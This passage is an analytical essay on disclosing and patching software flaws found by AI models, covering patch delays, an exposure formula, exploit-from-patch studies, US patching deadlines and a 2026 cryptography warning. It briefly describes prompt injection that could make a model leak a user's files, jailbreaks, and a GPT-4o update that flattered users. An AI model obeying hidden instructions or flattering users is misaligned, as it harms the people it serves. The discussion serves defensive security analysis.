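The EU's final rules answer part of the objection. The reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers already use, so the thousands of unexploited flaws that AI models have found are not added to the store. The first two reports need only a general description, and the full report isn't due until a fix or workaround exists. Someone who broke into the store would therefore find a list of vulnerable products with rough hints, but few complete instructions for exploiting them.

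But rough hints are more useful to attackers than they were in 2023. A model that can search a whole program will find a flaw faster if someone tells it which product to search and what kind of fault to look for. The PHP project brought its release forward after a leak that contained only identifiers. The national teams could reduce the risk by limiting who can read a report before a patch exists, and by using their power to delay when a fix is days away. Each such delay also does harm, because attackers are already using the flaw and defenders in other countries don't yet know to look for them.

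## Delaying patches, and the exposure that follows

After a private warning to a maintainer, users stay exposed until the maintainer has written a patch and users have installed it. Installation often takes longest.

### One flaw, step by step

In February 2026 Calif, working with Claude, found a flaw in nginx, a program that runs many of the world's websites. The flaw was in the code that lets visitors copy and move files on a server. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* gives the timeline up to the release of the fix.

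| Step | The nginx flaw | What usually takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Found in February, reported on 10 March | People must reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is |
| Reporting | F5, the company behind nginx, replied on 11 March | Very little |
| Writing the patch | F5 released a fixed version on 24 March | Finding a fix that breaks nothing else, then waiting for a release |
| Repackaging | AlmaLinux by about 10 April, one Red Hat update on 6 May, Alibaba Cloud Linux by about 29 May | Each supplier adapts the fix to the versions it supports |
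| Installing | Each server's owner decides | Testing, planned downtime, and machines that nobody looks after |

Red Hat (2026) dates its own update. The AlmaLinux and Alibaba dates come from Vulners, a database that lists when a scanning tool added a check for the corrected packages, so the packages may be a few days older. F5 needed two weeks to write the fix, but some people who get nginx through a Linux supplier may have waited about two months more, during which anyone could read the fix.

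The security firm Tuskira studied Anthropic's reports from the spring and found that maintainers typically acknowledged one within about five hours, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*.

The time it takes to write a patch is much less predictable, even within one project. On 26 March Anthropic reported two flaws to wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. One let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* shows that the maintainers patched it in 13 days. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the patch for the other came out after 90 days, which was the last day of Anthropic's deadline. Claude had rated that flaw high severity, but Anthropic's dashboard now lists it as low.

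A patch may also wait for the next regular release. On 6 May curl's maintainers learned of the one minor flaw that Mythos Preview had found in their code, and they planned to publish it with a release in late June, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). OpenSSL fixed 18 flaws in its June release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI*. Batching spares users from installing 18 separate updates, but a fix that is ready early has to wait for the others.

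Tuskira also notes that a single flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can end up in 18 or more separate packages. It estimates that a typical company installs a fix three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. Tuskira based this estimate on the usual length of each step and did not track individual patches to installation.

### A simple measure of exposure

Suppose that a vendor releases a patch on day 0, that installation rises evenly until everyone has it on day *D*, and that a working exploit appears on day *e*. On day *t*, the share of machines with the patch is *t/D*, so the share still exposed is 1 − *t/D*. Adding up the exposed share from day *e* to day *D* gives the average number of days for which a machine is exposed to a working exploit:

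exposure = (D − e)² / (2D)

On a graph, the exposure is the area of a triangle. Its base is the D − e days that remain when the exploit appears, and its height is the share of machines still unpatched on that day, (D − e)/D. If the exploit appears after everyone has installed the patch, the exposure is zero.

| Everyone has installed after | Exploit appears after | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
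| 63 days | 21 days | 14 days |
| 63 days | 1 day | 30.5 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 0 |
| 7 days | 1 day | 2.6 days |

When users install patches slowly, an exploit that arrives 20 days earlier more than doubles their exposure. If all users install within a week, their average exposure is only 2.6 days, even when the exploit appears the day after the patch. Defenders can't control how fast attackers write exploits, but they have some control over how fast they install patches.

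If everyone holds a patch for *w* days before starting to install it, and the exploit appears during the wait, the formula gives an exposure of (w − e) + D/2. Each extra day of waiting then adds a full day of exposure for every machine.

In practice, installation doesn't rise evenly until every machine is patched, because some machines never get the patch. If one in ten never does, those machines alone add about 36 days to the average exposure within a year. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one fully was 43 days. The formula also counts every exposed day equally, though attackers will never try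 most machines.

### The Glasswing backlog

The backlog of open-source flaws grew between Anthropic's May and November counts. The May figures come from Anthropic's progress report and its dashboard as of 22 May, and the November figures come from the dashboard as of 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those Claude rated serious) | 6,376 |
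| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that were patched doubled between May and November, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Over that period Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. Many of the reports counted in November were recent, so maintainers had had little time to fix them. But even if all 629 patches were for reports sent by 22 May, about three in five of those reports would still have had no patch in November, more than 160 days later.

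The comparison is inexact because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and because it has changed how it counts. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found in the autumn that many of its reports duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting the duplicates. The May total may still include some.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217

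Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 flaws as fixed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* and calls the result a staggering failure. Garrity counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with a hash commitment, or digital fingerprint, for each finding. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The ledger may be behind because Anthropic hides the details of a flaw until its waiting period ends, and perhaps marks many flaws as fixed only then.

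Garrity's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low, since he found 442 published flaw records that credit Anthropic. He divides 217 by all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has received. The fairer rate is 629 out of 5,087.

VulnCheck also reports that duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people found the flaws first. That would be important evidence of rediscovery, but Anthropic's ledger labels a finding "duplicate" when it matches another of Anthropic's own, and marks already known flaws differently. So the rise shows that Claude often reported the same flaw twice, and is little evidence of what attackers have found.

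The criticism of the backlog itself is sound. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, but this doesn't show that slow patching has done little harm so far. A flaw usually gets a public record once a fix exists, so these figures leave out most of the 4,458 flaws still waiting for one.

Neither count includes what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits fixes made quietly by companies such as Microsoft or Cisco. By May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. The partners could be fixing a far larger share of their flaws than the one in eight fixed in open-source software, but nobody has published the figures, so outsiders can't check.

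### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor reports that other people had generated with AI. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average is probably too low, because by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the quick fixes would have come first.

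A team that can fix five flaws a week won't fix any sooner if it receives 50 together, although the full list may help it choose the worst ones. Sending all 50 also starts 50 disclosure deadlines at once. Under Anthropic's 30-day limit for serious flaws from January 2027, the team would have fixed about 20 before the rest became due for publication, unless Anthropic granted extensions. A finder who sends the worst flaws first and holds back the rest leaves fewer unfixed flaws close to publication. But the maintainer can't fix flaws it doesn't know about, and somebody else may find one in the meantime.

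Curl is a good test of how much work the reports create, because its maintainers asked for them. They joined Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and on 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The results are in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| A bug, but not a security problem | 36 |
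| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but far too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities. About 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year, though curl had also raised its own bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the review, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. (VulnCheck cites an earlier tally, in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports and had nine left to assess.)

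A small library with one volunteer would probably have more real flaws among 45 reports than curl did, and much less time to find them.

Curl also changed its policy on 26 October to accept reports of low and medium severity only in public, partly so that anyone can help assess and fix them. For a minor flaw, extra help may be worth more than secrecy. The policy depends on rating severity correctly, because a serious flaw rated too low would be public before anyone had written a fix.

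Companies fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. Within three weeks of Anthropic launching Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers had used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing code they controlled, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private reports. The two can't be properly compared, since nobody outside Anthropic has published how serious the flaws were or how many firms took part. But the explanation is plausible, because a company can skip the reporting step and assign paid staff to the work.

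Money could narrow this gap. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into open-source security, including patching. Credits pay for AI models that help draft fixes, but not for the people who must review those fixes, and review was the slow part for curl.

### How fast a patch becomes an exploit

In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly AI models can turn a published patch into a working exploit. For Firefox, they used 18 security patches to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. They gave each model the source code changes and the program before and after each patch. For Windows, they used 21 patches to the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish that source code, so the models had only the compiled programs and Microsoft's public notices. The models had no internet access, and the researchers switched off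 their safeguards.

Each model got three attempts per flaw. The researchers first checked whether it could crash the old version but not the patched one, which would show it had found the right flaw. They then checked whether it could take control.

| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: crash | 14 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8: crash | 11 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview: working exploit | 8 | 8 |
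| Opus 4.8: working exploit | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview's first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

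Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers in waves, is one of the faster arrangements, according to Xiao and colleagues. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and it forces a restart on day 11. If installation rises evenly over those 11 days, an exploit that takes six hours to develop leaves machines exposed for a little over five days on average, while one that takes a month leaves no exposure.

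Firefox updates itself and needs only a restart, but its users were still exposed because Mozilla's developers work in public. The fix for a flaw usually appeared in the source code 19 days before the release that contained it. In the researchers' example, an attacker would have had an exploit about 18 days before any user could install the patch. Even if all users then updated within a week, the average exposure would be about 21.5 days, longer than the 14 days in the earlier table for a 63-day installation and a slow attacker.

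These results measure one step of an attack. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid notice. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine, and the Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine outside the browser. The reported times are the fastest of three attempts, so a typical attempt would take longer. Anthropic tested its own models, and Opus 4.8, the strongest model then on general sale, produced no working Windows exploit. But other models had overtaken Mythos Preview by the winter, so the June results are probably a low estimate of what the best models can do now.

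Companies often use the vendor's estimate of how likely an exploit is to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one with the lowest rating. The ratings reflect how hard a flaw is for a human expert to exploit, which is now a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

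### A patch is itself a disclosure

The study supports Project Zero's decision to stop delaying the full details of a flaw after its patch is released. When an expert needed several weeks to work out a flaw from its patch, withholding the details for a month gave users most of that month to install the fix. A capable model can now do the same work in hours for some flaws, so withholding the details does little to slow an attacker who has such a model.

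Withholding a flaw's details for a short time after its patch still protects some users. Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and an explanation might have helped it with some of them. Attackers with weaker models would gain more from an explanation. But users are exposed to the strongest attackers whether or not the details are public, so they should install the patch as quickly as they would if the details were public.

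One response is to shorten the time between the fix and the release. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. An open-source project can also prepare a security fix in private and publish the code on the day of the release, though it then loses outside review. Labelling a security fix as routine maintenance is worse, because a model can still analyze the change, while users have no reason to install it quickly.

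Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting remedy is to have fewer flaws, partly by moving important code to programming languages such as Rust that rule out common memory errors. But such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. The share may be higher in programs whose developers have spent less time removing memory errors.

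### Reasons to wait before installing

Patches can do damage too. A fix can change a program's timing or make it reject data it used to accept, and one update can force several others. Tuskira says that companies commonly test updates to ordinary software packages for two to six weeks, and longer for encryption, for devices such as medical equipment, and in regulated industries.

The best-known example of a bad update is from 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protective software on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million machines, many of which needed repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had sent it to all its customers at once. The update was a file that helps the software recognise attacks, and CrowdStrike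 did not release such files in stages as it did new versions of the program.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollout for these updates. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of machines for the first two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed, assuming engineers had noticed the fault as quickly. The other 99% would have waited two hours. This is a strong argument for releasing updates in waves but a weak one for waiting weeks, because most of the benefit comes in the first hours. Longer testing helps with less obvious faults, such as a payroll rounding error that people may not notice until the end of the month.

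How long a company should test a patch depends on the expected losses from installing a faulty patch and from being attacked during the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patch in 500 would cause an outage costing $100,000, and that testing would catch it. Testing then saves $200 per patch on average. If a successful attack would cost $2 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on each day of exposure, each day of testing costs $200 on average, so the company should test for a day at most. For a machine that attackers can't reach from the internet, the daily chance might be 100 times smaller, which would justify testing for up to 100 days.

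Software developers have another reason to wait before updating. Their programs include many free packages that other people write, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version. In September 2025 attackers did this to chalk, debug and other very popular JavaScript packages, and the malicious versions were online for about two hours. The security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten such attacks that year and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a developer who refused any version younger than seven days would have avoided those eight. Security companies scan new packages as they appear, so somebody will usually find the problem even if most users wait. Waiting does less against a patient attacker. In 2024 a backdoor hidden in the compression tool XZ Utils went unnoticed for about five weeks.

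A blanket seven-day wait would also delay security fixes. If everyone waits seven days and then installs over the next seven, an exploit that appears on day 1 leaves them exposed for 9.5 days on average, compared with 2.6 without the wait. It is more sensible to delay routine updates and let fixes for known flaws through. GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to developers, works this way. An attacker could disguise a malicious version as an urgent fix, so developers should check for a public warning about the flaw.

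### Three days for the US government

The US government sorts flaws by risk in a similar way. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, issued a new directive on patching. CISA (2026) said one reason was that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack. Federal patching deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

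The deadline now depends on four things: whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or partial control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a company that sells scanning tools, sets out the result:

| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Attackers already use the flaw and it gives total control |
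| 3 days | Some other dangerous combinations, such as a machine on the internet, an attack that can run automatically, and total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already use, and several risky ones that they don't |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations |
| Next major upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four conditions |

(Federal News Network describes a simpler rule, three days for any flaw that meets at least three of the conditions. Tenable's version follows the directive's own table, so it is probably more accurate.)

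If installations are spread evenly up to the deadline and an exploit appears after one day, shortening the deadline from 14 days to three cuts the average exposure from six days to about 0.7. The check for intruders covers a risk the formula leaves out, since a patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it was installed.

Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies can disable software or take it off the internet instead of patching it within three days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that taking a system off the internet can lengthen its deadline. An agency that can do without a service for a few days can therefore test the patch without leaving the machine exposed.

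At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA says this will free staff for urgent work. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of known exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can manage three days yet. The full timelines become binding on 7 December 2026, so there is no compliance record yet to show whether agencies can meet them. In an early case, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until 29 October to install the PHP fixes, eight days after their release.

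### Flaws in AI models themselves

AI models have their own flaws, such as following instructions hidden in a web page or being vulnerable to new jailbreaks. Developers usually can't fix these by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training. They have to train the model further, which may not stop reworded versions of the same trick, or put a filter around the model, as Anthropic did with the new classifier for Fable 5.

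When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can change it on its own servers without anyone installing anything, so *D* in the formula is close to zero. Mistakes spread just as fast, though. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. A staged rollout helps here as well, but it may not catch a change in manner that looks harmless in any single conversation. Business customers also often ask to stay on a particular version of a model to keep their products' behavior consistent. This in effect postpones a patch, unless the developer's filters work on the old version too.

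With open weights, the developer can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. It doesn't know who has copies, and many people will have trained modified models from the old one that carry the same flaw. How much this matters depends on whom the flaw harms. If hidden instructions can make a model leak its user's files, the user wants the new version, and the fix spreads like an ordinary patch, with some machines slow to update. If the flaw is that the model will help its user attack other people, the attacker will keep the old copy, and *D* will never arrive.

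A company that runs an open model for its customers can put a filter in front of it the day it learns of a problem, and can make normal updates to the software that runs the model. An attacker running the same model at home will leave the filter out.

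## Warning now and explaining later

Someone who knows of a danger can announce that it exists, tell people what to do about it, and hold back the details until they are less useful to attackers.

The effect of an early warning depends on which details it leaves out. Withholding the name of the affected system hurts defenders most, because they can't tell whether they are exposed. Withholding how someone found the flaw does defenders little harm at first, but it stops other researchers from checking the work or looking for similar flaws. Withholding how to use the flaw slows attackers down, but defenders need some of the same information to spot an attack in progress.

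### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Most secure websites and messaging services rely on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can scramble a message or check a signature with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can unscramble messages or sign them. A large enough quantum computer could break the two common older kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2024 the US standards agency NIST finished a set of replacements, known as post-quantum standards. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. In March 2026, Google wanted the switch done by 2029, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*.

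While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic then separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The models found these without a quantum computer, and both companies told the US government. The NSA, which protects American government communications and breaks foreign ones, reportedly asked them to pause such research, or to do it only in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA made this request before any rumours had begun.

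The rumours that emerged were about something else. On 16 November Anthropic had privately shared four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with outside cryptographers. Ten days later the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating that RSA-2048, a very common form of RSA, had been broken. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. Their main result was a quantum attack that is far too slow to threaten the standards.

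On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, and called the threat significant. The same day, in a joint statement with two other US agencies, it assessed that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* treated this as a disagreement. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explained there that the two texts are about different questions, because few people are in danger today but adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read later.

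Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's advice that evening. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued their own joint statement. By then the public record looked like this:

| Question | What officials and the companies had said | What they withheld |
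|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some cryptography in use today, though not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
| How bad is it? | No immediate threat to the public | How much computing an attack would take |
| Who found it, and when? | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, "in recent months" | The methods and the exact dates |
| What should people do? | Move to the post-quantum standards faster | When the details will appear |

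Without the missing dates, readers can't tell how long the warning took. Anyone who records traffic after the discovery but before its owner switches encryption can keep it until an attack becomes practical, so a late warning leaves more traffic exposed that no later fix can protect.

### Acting on a warning that names no algorithm

The December warning was useful without naming the weak algorithm because it pointed people to the new standards. Anyone who has moved to them no longer depends on the weak older algorithm, whichever it is. By contrast, a notice that some unnamed program has a flaw would be useless, since nobody can replace all their software.

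For secrecy, many people had already moved to post-quantum methods without knowing it. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that 52% of Firefox's secure connections have post-quantum protection, and Whitehouse gave a figure of about 70% for British internet traffic. These connections usually combine an old method with ML-KEM, so an attacker must break both. Websites whose servers don't yet support this can act on the warning immediately.

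Signatures are harder. A browser verifies that it has reached the real bank by checking that a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, has signed the bank's certificate. No publicly trusted authority issues post-quantum certificates yet, so for some months website operators must choose among the older algorithms, and to do that they need to know which one is weak.

Experts worked out a probable answer within hours. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He considered RSA and the larger curve P-384 possible stopgaps. Within two days, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that its browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. It gave no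 reason beyond "increased urgency". Google was reportedly among the firms briefed, so its choice of curve was a strong hint. Mozilla, which had no inside information, also began moving away from P-256.

Other hints conflicted. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. Asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" (Gongora, *Digital security*). But Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on the *Financial Times*, cited sources who said RSA-2048 was at no urgent risk. A bank that believed Prince would see little point in replacing a P-256 certificate with an RSA one, yet Google's deadline pushes the bank's supplier to do that.

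Informed parties also disagreed about the pace. Prince brought Cloudflare's deadline forward from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic moved theirs to the first half of 2027. Britain's NCSC kept its targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else, and Whitehouse called that timetable sufficient, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. A hospital that has not been briefed has to choose which timetable to follow. The choice may not matter much for its website, because the certificate authority will probably handle the change. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted about one in four current web certificates as affected by Chrome's rule and expects nearly all of them to expire before the deadline anyway. Medical devices and archived records are not renewed automatically in this way.

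The most useful missing fact is probably how much easier the weakness makes an attack. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any computer. A shortcut could cut that number a millionfold and still leave the attack impractical, or it could cut it enough to put the attack within reach of a rich state. Mozilla assumes the worse case and plans for a narrow threat to a few valuable targets. The consultant Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, did not think the browser makers' haste suggested that they believed a practical break existed.

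Withholding the algorithm's name therefore gained very little time, but the method has a better chance of staying secret. A software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, whereas a website that changes algorithms reveals only which one it has abandoned. So warning first and explaining later suits cryptography better than it suits ordinary software, where a model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

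### Three findings, three amounts of secrecy

Anthropic had handled two other cryptographic findings in 2026 differently. On 28 July it publicly disclosed that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The weakness cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million (2²⁶), according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. Because HAWK was only a candidate, disclosing the weakness exposed hardly anyone and saved others from adopting the scheme.

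The lattice papers concerned standards that people already use, but the attack was impractical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the outside reviewers, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. Anthropic held the papers for two weeks of private review and then published them. By contrast, the companies are withholding details of the December weaknesses, which affect widely used cryptography and might matter in practice.

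The two weeks of review did some harm. The mathematician Elliot Glazer wrote that keeping the lattice result secret had caused unnecessary panic, and he called the secrecy shameful. Much of the panic came from speculation about RSA-2048, which the papers didn't address. But Anthropic couldn't have been sure the attack was harmless until cryptographers had checked it, and two weeks is a short time for that. A brief public note on 16 November, giving the subject and a publication date, might have prevented most of the speculation.

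### Whether the research should pause

The companies announced no pause on 5 December. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that they had restricted access to the findings. As of 4 December nobody had officially confirmed the NSA's request, so we can only guess at the agency's reasoning.

One reasonable argument for a pause is that people already have the advice they need. Finding a second weakness in an algorithm that everyone should be abandoning wouldn't change what anyone does, but it would create another secret to protect until the move is finished, which will take many organisations years. Any researcher who knows a method could leak it, and a thief who stole a finished attack wouldn't have to do the work of discovering it.

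Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues against slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure of discoveries and closer coordination with the security agencies, especially where defenders need time to prepare. But she argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that slowing legitimate research wouldn't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

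The strength of this argument depends on how close other laboratories are. Two American companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a third could. This evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weakness, but they haven't said whether they did. If foreign laboratories are a year or more behind, a pause of a few months could still give defenders a real head start.

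A better argument against a general pause is that it would leave the world moving to algorithms that nobody with the strongest models was testing. Governments are now urging everybody to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the best evidence that these are sound is that capable attackers have tried and failed to break them. Anthropic wrote that its lattice papers had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use. Valsorda drew some comfort from the same papers, because they show that the laboratories are looking at the new standards and that this is the best they have found.

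A narrower pause, covering only the older algorithms, would avoid this, but it would be hard to enforce because a technique that works on one kind of mathematics sometimes carries over to another. Confining the work to small teams, as the NSA reportedly offered as an alternative, would sacrifice less if the teams may still publish what they learn about the new standards. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These may slow academic cryptographers too, as Fable 5's classifiers slow honest security researchers.

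### Hash commitments

A holder who keeps the details secret can still make a claim that others can check later. The simplest way is a hash commitment. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, or to recover a long, unpredictable text from its fingerprint. The holder can therefore publish the fingerprint today and the text next year, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that they match.

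Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such fingerprints for the software flaws that its models find. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding's details made with a function called SHA-3-512. An entry opens in stages:

1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date.
2. After the report, Anthropic adds the finding's status, its discovery date and the severity ratings.
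3. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project, the type of flaw and an identifier, and publishes the details.

If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the list with a mark, so the company can't quietly delete its mistakes.

A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly this text by the time the hash appeared. The date in the ledger is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. A sceptic who wants a firm date can save a copy of the ledger.

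A matching hash doesn't show that a report is correct. If Anthropic had published a hash of each of the 45 reports it sent to curl in November, all 45 hashes would match, although curl's maintainers judged that only five of the reports described vulnerabilities.

A careless commitment can also leak the secret. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said that he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice work and posted a hash of the main paper's title. By 7:10 the next morning someone had recovered the title, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, presumably by hashing likely titles until one matched. Hoskinson hadn't used the usual protection, a salt, which is a long random string added to the text before hashing and revealed with it afterwards.

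OpenAI and Anthropic did not include a hash in their December statement. A salted hash would have revealed nothing to attackers, and it would later have let outsiders check what each company knew on 5 December and whether both had found the same weakness.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can do what a hash can't, which is to show that a claim is true while keeping its basis secret. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Elliptic curves provide a compact example. A curve has a fixed starting point *G*. The owner of a key picks a secret number *x* and publishes the point *Q* = *xG*, meaning *G* added to itself *x* times. Going from *x* to *Q* is easy, and getting from *Q* back to *x* is the hard problem on which the system's security depends. The owner can prove that they know *x* as follows:

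1. The owner picks a random number *k* and sends the point *R* = *kG*.
2. The checker replies with a random number *c*.
3. The owner sends *s* = *k* + *cx*.
4. The checker confirms that *sG* = *R* + *cQ*.

The equation holds because *sG* = *kG* + *cxG*. Someone who doesn't know *x* can prepare an *R* that works for one value of *c*, but has almost no chance of guessing which value the checker will send. The exchange is convincing only because *R* is sent before *c*. The checker learns nothing about *x*, since anyone could produce numbers that fit the equation by choosing *s* and *c* first and computing *R* from them.

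A laboratory that could break P-256 could prove it without revealing its method. Outsiders would generate a point *Q* whose discrete logarithm *x* nobody knows, for example from the text of that day's newspaper, and the laboratory would then prove that it had found *x*. This would show the public that the break was real and practical.

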